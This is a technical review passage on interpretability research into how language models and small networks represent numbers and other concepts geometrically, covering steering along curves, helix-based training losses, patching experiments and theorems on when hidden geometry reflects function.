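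Each of Llama's MLP neurons computes two dot products, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the results. This could supply the products in the formulas. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, one factor depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary sums, both factors depend on both numbers, so the neurons don't follow the textbook formula exactly.

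Swapping vectors between tasks confirms that the tasks share a calculation. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). Over 60% of such swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers too large by exactly 100, and none produced a month. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps gave the correct sum. The error therefore often came later, when the model converted the number into a month.

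They also changed the angles on the number circles, using probes trained only on ordinary addition. This moved the answers about months, weekdays and hours to the intended values, although the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. In a smaller test, they removed two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even. Probability then moved to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as expected if the circle of 2 separates neighbours.

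### Moving along a curve or straight across it

Ordinary steering moves the residual vector in a straight line. A straight line between two points on a circle passes through the inside of the circle. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, the vector's dot product is 0.90 with Tuesday and 0.22 with Monday. Halfway along the straight line, these values are 0.20 and 0.05. Tuesday and Wednesday still have the highest dot products of the weekdays there, but by a much smaller margin, so other words can more easily score higher.

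In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". They took the layer-28 residual vectors, kept the 64 main directions, averaged the vectors that led to the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the model's vector with each of 50 points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the same ends.

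Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary predictions and measured how far the steered predictions were from it. This table shows the average distance along each route:

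| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the distance was 2.8 times smaller along the curve. But the curve runs through or near the average vectors for all the answers in between, so at those points the model receives vectors similar to those it normally processes. A path of short straight segments between the same averages might reduce the distance just as much. The comparison shows that a single straight line is a poor route between distant answers, but not whether the smooth bends between neighbouring answers matter.

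The reverse test depends less on the fitted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of natural predictions and had an optimiser search within the 32 leading directions for residual vectors that would produce them. In the months task, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. The curve also matched better than the line in the other three tasks, though its R² was only 0.47 in the ages task.

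They also tested a shape that the model had to learn from the prompt. They arranged arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk through neighbouring words. The model's vectors formed a curved sheet, and moving a vector along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted column while mostly preserving the row. Word statistics from training can explain the month circle, but they could not have placed these words on a grid.

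The experiments on the four question tasks use layer 28 of a 32-layer model. Because this layer is close to the end, they mainly show how vectors that already contain an answer control the output. They don't show that the model found the answer by moving along the curve. The researchers also leave open whether there is a curve for refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious set of ordered answers.

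### Giving a model the helix during training

If a helix helps with addition, training a model to arrange its number vectors in one might help it learn to add. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tested this by adding a term to the training loss. The term compares the dot products between the model's number vectors, after subtracting their mean, with the dot products between points on a helix. It favors vectors arranged like the helix, and shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole set of vectors doesn't change the term.

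They trained models with 53 million parameters on 300 million tokens, of which 2% were addition problems with numbers up to 999. The extra term was active from 5% to 40% of the way through training. Average accuracy on new problems over all of training was 18.4% without the term and 69.9% with it. This average depends on how early a model learns as well as how well it learns, so it overstates the difference that would remain after long training. When both versions trained on four times as many tokens, the averages were 68.7% without the term and 85.1% with it.

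A helix with the numbers in shuffled order gave no gain, so not just any extra training term would help. The shape also had to suit the task. Adding 3 turns every point on a circle by the same angle, but multiplying by 3 moves 1 by two steps and 2 by four. When the researchers fine-tuned early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on three operations at once, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 percentage points and lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12 points.

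These gains show that the helix is useful for learning addition, but not that a normally trained model uses one. In a setting with more arithmetic, using separate circles for each digit worked almost as well, with an average accuracy of 84.9% compared with 88.2% for the helix. The helix also added little when the tokeniser split numbers into digits. It therefore seems to help mainly by encoding how a number like 47 divides into tens and units, which is hidden when 47 is a single token.

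Hong and colleagues had to change the vectors after training to find out what a model uses. In normally pretrained OLMo-2 models that could add, replacing a number's helix coordinates with those of a wrong number made accuracy collapse. Moving the coordinates onto a perfect helix never improved accuracy, perhaps because the later layers had already adapted to the imperfect one.

Another experiment shows that the helix helps models add and that they use it when adding. The researchers left some three-digit numbers out of all arithmetic problems, so these numbers appeared only in ordinary text. Without the extra term, models correctly added those from 700 to 999 at most about 11% of the time. When the term kept their embedding vectors on the helix throughout training, accuracy rose to 99%. The researchers then gave one of these numbers the coordinates of another. In seven of eight training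 runs, the model answered 94–99% of the problems as if it had received the other number.

The method may not extend far beyond arithmetic. In a fine-tuning test with 36 kinds of concept, shapes that did not already contain the answers gave robust gains only for numbers and months.

### Predicting mistakes from narrow angles

When a model uses two concepts at once, the angle between their directions can affect how easily later layers separate them. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has (0.6, 0.8). When both are present with strength 1, the residual vector is (1.6, 0.8). Its dot product with A's direction is 1.6, although A's true strength is 1. A later layer can correct this by using the weights (1, −0.75), which have a dot product of zero with B's direction. But these weights have length 1.25, so they amplify random noise by 25%. If the cosine between A and B rises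 from 0.6 to 0.95, the corresponding weights have length 3.2 and multiply the noise by 3.2.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. For two concepts, their measure ranks combinations by the absolute value of the cosine between the vectors. They first subtract the average vector of each group of similar prompts, because the raw angles mostly reflected differences such as the type of prompt.

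One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers took one vector from a question about the book's author and another from a question about George Orwell's birth year. They included only cases where the model answered both simple questions correctly. In Llama-3.2-3B, they grouped the two-step questions by interference and found that groups with more interference had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns.

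Grouping averages out the variation between questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method predicts a single answer. The researchers also trained small models on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", and reported correlations for individual commands. These were only between −0.07 and −0.28 in models trained on 4% or 8% of the distinct commands. The measure can still be useful for choosing hard test questions, because that only requires finding a set with more errors than average.

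It also predicted which facts models would fail to recall in other languages, using the angles between an English version of the fact and directions typical of the language. This worked better than the baseline in every case except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store such facts directly in Chinese.

None of these tests changed an angle to see whether the mistakes disappeared. In SCAN, the researchers ruled out other explanations, such as command length and how often concepts appeared together. In large models, though, narrow angles could still occur alongside something else that makes the task difficult. Moving the two vectors apart while preserving the rest of the information would better test whether interference causes the mistakes.

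A related attempt at prediction failed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tried to predict which pairs of skills would interfere in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B from features derived from probes of single skills. None of its eight tests on new pairs was significant, and a rank correlation over 24 pairs was −0.16. The study used different features and examined a different kind of interference, so it doesn't contradict the results for two-step questions. It does give a reason to test the angle measure separately on each new kind of task.

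## When the shape is present but the computation uses only part of it

The line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate one curve to match another, and several models represent numbers on a helix and use it to add them. Other operations on the same numbers may need much less of the shape. For example, finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which a single coordinate that rises with the number would provide. The helix's period-10 circle doesn't provide that order, because 19 and 29 share a position on it.

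### Comparing two numbers in Qwen

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model gets every pair right, and its residual vectors for the numbers lie on a curve.

Their main tool was patching. Asked for the larger of two numbers, the model answers 99 when given 99 and 61, and 61 when given 12 and 61. During the run with 12 and 61, they replaced part of the vector at "12" with its value from the run with 99. If that part encodes the number's size, the model should now choose the first number. When the patch worked, the model answered "12", not "99", so the patch changed which number the model chose without changing that number's digits.

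By layer 13, one direction in the vector at the first number encodes that number's size. In layer 14, a single attention head copies this size to the second number's position and adds it along a new direction. Another direction at that position already encodes the second number's size. The two directions span a plane and are nearly perpendicular (their cosine is −0.08), so the sizes remain separate when added, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps the number of characters remaining separate from the length of the next word.

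A straight line in this plane separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest, so a single neuron could make the comparison, but the model uses two stages. Six neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond only within limited ranges of the two numbers. Some of them compare the numbers within a range, and others only detect the range. Six neurons in the layer-15 MLP combine these results, and most of them respond one way whenever the second number is larger and the opposite way whenever it is smaller. Together they encode which number is larger along one direction in the residual stream.

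This table shows how often each patch made the model's answer start with the first digit of the intended number, across 400 test cases:

| Replaced part | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | – |
| Whole vector at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Size direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
| Plane with both sizes, before the layer-14 MLP | 81% | 94.8% |
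| Whole vector at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The best evidence is that replacing two dimensions out of 3,584 worked nearly as well as replacing the whole vector. When Hindupur and colleagues repeated the patch of the plane but held the 12 neurons at their unpatched values, the patch worked much less often.

Replacing the whole vector also copies information that the comparison doesn't need. In one case, the model was given 71 and 52, and the patch came from a run with 71 and 89. Replacing only the size direction gave the answer 52. Replacing the whole layer-13 vector at the second number gave 59, which combines the 5 of 52 with the 9 of 89. The patch was applied at the second digit, so the rest of the vector seems to carry that digit's identity.

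The 7.2% in the table is harder to explain. The whole vector from the other run includes the same value along the size direction, so some other part of it must counteract the change. The comparison therefore can't depend on that direction alone. The researchers found the direction by searching for the one whose replacement best changed the answer, and they acknowledge that such searches can find shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, but both searches could have found the same shortcut. The plane is less open to this objection because its direction for the second number is the main direction of variation in the vectors.

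With three numbers, the model again adds separate directions. At the second and third numbers, it also marks whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head later gathers these marks at the end of the prompt. The evidence here is weaker because the patches shifted the logits but often didn't change the answer. All these patches show that the directions can control the comparison, but the model might be able to compare the numbers without them.

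### Order and identity in the same vector

If one direction is enough for comparison, the rest of the curve may serve some other operation. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies this in a small model trained on numbers from 1 to 1,000 to report the largest number so far. For the sequence 3, 8, 5, 9, the correct outputs are 3, 8, 8, 9.

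The model has one embedding vector per number, a single attention step and a separate output table without biases. Attention scores are plain dot products between embedding vectors, and the output layer receives a weighted average of those vectors. The model predicted correctly at over 99.9% of positions.

In this task, the largest number has to get the most attention, and the output layer then has to identify it. Suppose the vectors for 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Each has its highest dot product with (3, 0), so the largest number gets the most attention. The researchers prove that, for given margins between the scores, vectors along a single ray like this have the smallest total squared length. But an output layer without biases assigns the same top token to all vectors that share a direction, so it can't distinguish these three.

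A second coordinate solves the problem. Suppose the input vectors for 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the output vectors are (2, −1), (4, −4) and (6, −9). The input vector for 2 then gives logits of 3, 4 and 3, so the output is 2. The outputs for 1 and 3 are also correct. The input vectors lie on a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin, so the task doesn't require a curve.

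The trained vectors form a curve anyway. Their main direction of variation accounts for 70% of the variance, and position along it rises almost perfectly with the number. The researchers call the part of a vector along this direction its order component and the remainder its readout component. Because the two are perpendicular, every attention score splits into a sum:

E(q)·E(k) = a(q)a(k) + r(q)·r(k)

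Here E(q) is the vector of the number at the current position, E(k) is the vector of a number that position attends to, a is the coordinate along the order direction, and r is the readout component. The order term accounts for nearly all the variation in the scores.

To test whether the model uses the two components differently, the researchers swapped them separately. Suppose the sequence contains 400 and later 550, which would normally replace 400 as the output. If the vector for 400 receives the order component of 700, it should still rank above 550, so the model should keep outputting "400" after 550 appears. If it receives the readout component of 700 instead, the model should output "700" until 550 appears and then switch to "550".

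| Exchanged part | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% of positions | under 1% |
| Readout component | under 3% | 92% |

Exchanging the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly. The 40% is low mainly because attention is not sharp enough when the competing numbers are close. In such cases, the patched vector usually had the highest score, but attention gave too much weight to the other numbers. In another test, the researchers replaced a new maximum with a number too small to be the maximum, then gave that number the order component of the one it replaced. The model output the small number in 87% of examples.

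Exchanging the part along the second main direction, or along random directions, transferred neither order nor identity. This control is weak because these exchanges moved the vectors by an average of only 2.2 and 1.1, compared with 12.5 along the order direction. Exchanging the readout component had a large effect on identity but left the order almost intact, which is better evidence that the size of the movement alone doesn't explain the results.

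The separation is imperfect for neighbouring numbers. If the sequence is 500, 499, the model has to score 500 higher than it scores 499 with itself. The readout components of different numbers are nearly perpendicular, so each has a much larger dot product with itself than with another, which favours 499. For pairs of neighbouring numbers, accuracy was 56% when the larger number came first and 97% when it came second.

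Hindupur and colleagues contrast a "crystal-like" view, in which a curve works as one object, with a "clay-like" view, in which different operations use different parts of it. Either view can be right, depending on the operation. Steering along the curve worked better than steering straight across it when the aim was to pass through every weekday in order, but choosing the larger of two numbers needs only the component that represents order.

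They also changed the model to find the source of the order direction. When they replaced dot products in the attention step with negative squared distances, the largest component's share of the variance fell from 70% to 2.7%. Under this rule every number is closest to itself, so a larger number can never get the highest score. The model still reached 96.3% accuracy by a method the researchers did not analyse. When they changed the output layer to use distances instead, the order direction remained. The order direction therefore depends on how the model compares numbers, not just on numbers having an order.

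### Directions that a probe can read

In the running-maximum model, a linear probe recovered the numbers from the embedding vectors with an R² of 0.981. But the cosine between the probe's direction and the order direction was only 0.216, an angle of about 78°.

For example, suppose the vector for the number i is (i + 3s, s), where s is a small quantity that varies irregularly from number to number. The vectors vary mainly along the first axis, so their dot products depend mainly on the first coordinate. The probe (1, −3) recovers i exactly because it subtracts the 3s term, but its cosine with the first axis is only 0.32. A probe's weights depend on what it has to cancel as well as on where the information lies. The low cosine shows that an accurate probe can be a poor guide to the direction that attention uses, although it doesn't prove that a patch along the probe's direction would fail.

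The usual way to check whether a model uses the direction a probe has found is to remove that direction from the vectors and measure how much worse the model performs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this test to Elazar and others. It also describes an earlier control that tests the probe itself, in which researchers give words random labels to see how well the probe can do by memorising them.

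Such removals can have almost no effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many properties of the puzzle from the network's internal states, but removing the corresponding directions had about as much effect as removing random ones. Replacing whole states had a much larger effect. The network may store the same information in several places, so a removal with little effect shows only that the network doesn't depend on that one direction, not that it ignores the information.

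*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looked for a better way to choose what to remove. It started with a probe that distinguishes true from false statements and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few learned features. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe.

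### Layers with clear categories and little effect

The layer with the clearest structure may also not be the one where an intervention has the most effect. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between number vectors in six models. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers, as if one-digit and two-digit numbers formed separate groups. A similar gap appeared at 100, but not at 15 or between cold and hot temperatures.

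Only two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, put the boundary at or near 10 when prompted to sort numbers by digit count, so the groups also exist in models that fail this task. In Llama 3, "9" and "10" are each a single token, so a difference in token count can't fully explain the grouping.

Cacioli then tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct by adding a direction that separates the two groups while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. The table shows the resulting change in confidence, measured as the difference between the logits of the two options, which was normally about 8:

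| Layer | Category direction | Random direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The number geometry was clearest in the middle and later layers, peaking near layer 23, but the effect at layer 23 was less than a tenth of the effect at layer 5. Cacioli concludes that the most interpretable layer is not the one that performs the computation.

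The size of the intervention makes this conclusion less certain. Cacioli set the length of the added vector by the length of the probe's weights. Residual vectors grow through the layers, and a probe generally needs smaller weights to read the same category from longer vectors. The added vector may therefore have been shorter at later layers, where even a vector of the same length would change the residual vector's direction less. Random vectors of the same length as the added vector also lost most of their effect at later layers. The ratio of the category vector's effect to theirs was only about twice as large at layer 5 as at layer 23. Scaling the added vector to the length of the residual vectors at each layer would be a fairer test. The results still show that clear category structure doesn't guarantee a large effect, but they don't show that later layers make no use of that structure.

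### One function, many geometries

These experiments concern particular models. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general result for networks with two layers and no activation function. Such a network computes

output = W₂W₁x

where x is the input and W₁x is the hidden vector. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same but can change the distances and angles between hidden vectors.

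Suppose the inputs for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network should return them unchanged. The table shows three networks, with the rows of each output matrix W₂ separated by a semicolon:

| | Hidden "cat" | Hidden "dog" | Cosine | Output matrix | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | [1, 0; 0, 1] | unchanged |
| Network B | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | [1, −10; 0, 10] | unchanged |
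| Network C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | [0, 1; 1, 0] | swapped |

Networks A and B compute the same function, although the hidden vectors for "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular in A and nearly parallel in B. Networks A and C have identical hidden vectors but opposite outputs. Comparing hidden geometry would therefore match A with C, even though A behaves like B.

The theorem leaves a lot of freedom in how the hidden vectors are arranged. In one demonstration, the researchers took a network that had learned a hierarchy of items and chose weights that arranged its hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. In simulations, a probe fitted to the hidden vectors soon failed as the weights drifted among solutions that gave the same outputs. How well one network's hidden vectors predicted another's depended more on the kind of solution each network used than on whether they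 computed the same function.

Language models have less of this freedom, because normalisation limits it in the residual stream and activation functions limit it inside MLPs. But there are other ways to change the geometry of a layer that has an activation function.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out which changes leave a network's output the same, for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function. They show that all the changes they consider reduce to adding, duplicating or rescaling the signals that neurons compute. For example, two identical neurons with output weights of 1 and −1 cancel exactly, so adding them doesn't affect the output, but they do contribute to the dot products between hidden vectors. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing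 its output weight by 10 also preserves the function, but it multiplies the neuron's contribution to those dot products by 100.

Theiss and colleagues showed this with XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. For each network, they made a table of the dot products between its hidden vectors, then compared networks by correlating their tables. By adding and rescaling neurons, they produced two networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, and two that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables.

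The range of possible correlations with any fixed reference table grows with the network's width, up to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If the test inputs are few enough and in general position, the limit is almost the full range from −1 to 1. For 100 such inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach that limit.

### Simple features take up more of the space

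These constructions show that misleading geometry is possible, but they don't show whether training produces it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses trained networks whose geometry is misleading even though no one rearranged their weights. One small network learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can detect and a hard one that no weighted sum can. The network got both right on new inputs, and its output layer read both in the same way. Yet in its last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

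Suppose the hidden vector is (3e, h), where e is 1 or −1 depending on the easy property and h is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The output layer can read both properties equally reliably, each from the sign of one coordinate. But two inputs that differ only in the hard property have a cosine of 0.8, while two that differ only in the easy property have a cosine of −0.8. A plot or a table of similarities would therefore suggest that the network mostly computes e.

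Part of the bias arises because networks usually learn simple features first. Training the network on the hard property beforehand narrowed the gap. The hard property itself also contributes. A network can compute a function like XOR in several ways, which give hidden vectors that no linear map can convert into one another, so the property's variance can spread over many directions. Similar biases appeared in transformers.

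This also affects comparisons between models. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

Interventions don't fully show which parts of the shape the computation uses, because researchers usually choose what to change by first looking for strong patterns. If they patch only the directions with the most variation, they can confirm that those directions matter but miss one with little variation that matters as much. A strong intervention can also overwhelm the effects of other features, so that one mechanism looks like the only one.

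Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so that decrypting the result gives the right answer. The intermediate values contain all the necessary information but are designed to show no recognisable pattern. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, which suggests one reason trained networks have simpler representations.

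### How noise and weight costs narrow the choice

The main reply to the dissociation theorems is that real networks don't choose at random among equivalent solutions. Network B above needs output weights of 10 to separate two nearly parallel vectors, so a small error in a hidden vector becomes a large error in the output. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled random errors in the weights, the expected loss rises with

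|hidden vectors|² + |output weights|²

where each term adds up all the squared numbers. For network A this is 2 + 2 = 4, and for network B it is 2.01 + 201 = 203.01. No network with the same function has a total below 4. Every network that reaches this minimum has the same lengths and angles between its hidden vectors as network A, so only rotations and reflections remain.

Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect. The noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same for A and B, so it affects both equally. Performance on new data also depends only on this product, so good performance doesn't determine the hidden geometry either. A geometry that reflects the task is therefore evidence of some pressure on the weights or hidden vectors, not merely of good generalisation.

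The same pattern appeared in networks with ReLU neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. Without noise, adding neurons with no output, duplicating neurons or rescaling them left the test error unchanged. With noise in the weights, the altered networks got worse faster than the originals, though duplicating neurons did less harm because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out.

For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues identify conditions under which the geometry reflects the function. The network must have the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among all versions related by their three operations. A cancelling pair of neurons adds to this sum without contributing to the output, so a network with the smallest sum has no such pairs if it can express the function without them. Minimizing the sum also fixes the scale of each neuron. A neuron with input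 and output weights of 1 adds 2 to the sum, while the equivalent neuron with weights of 10 and 0.1 adds 100.01.

At the minimum, each neuron type's weight in the dot products equals the size of its contribution to the function. If those contributions are also linearly independent, all sufficiently wide ReLU networks have the same hidden geometry. Inferring function from geometry is then much safer. All six XOR solutions the researchers analysed satisfy these conditions.

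Language model training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so pushes in this direction. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model reaches the minimum, and the proofs don't cover networks with many layers and attention. Lampinen and colleagues also report that the bias towards simple features generally persists under weight decay. Even a uniquely determined geometry would not show which part of a vector a given operation uses.

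Different networks often develop similar geometries, which suggests that something limits the geometries they can develop. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The networks may all share the same easy features, which dominate every comparison, or learning and efficient computation may restrict the possible solutions. The transfers between language models by Cheng and colleagues give some support to the second explanation, at least for stored facts, because they show that the shared geometry includes information the models use.
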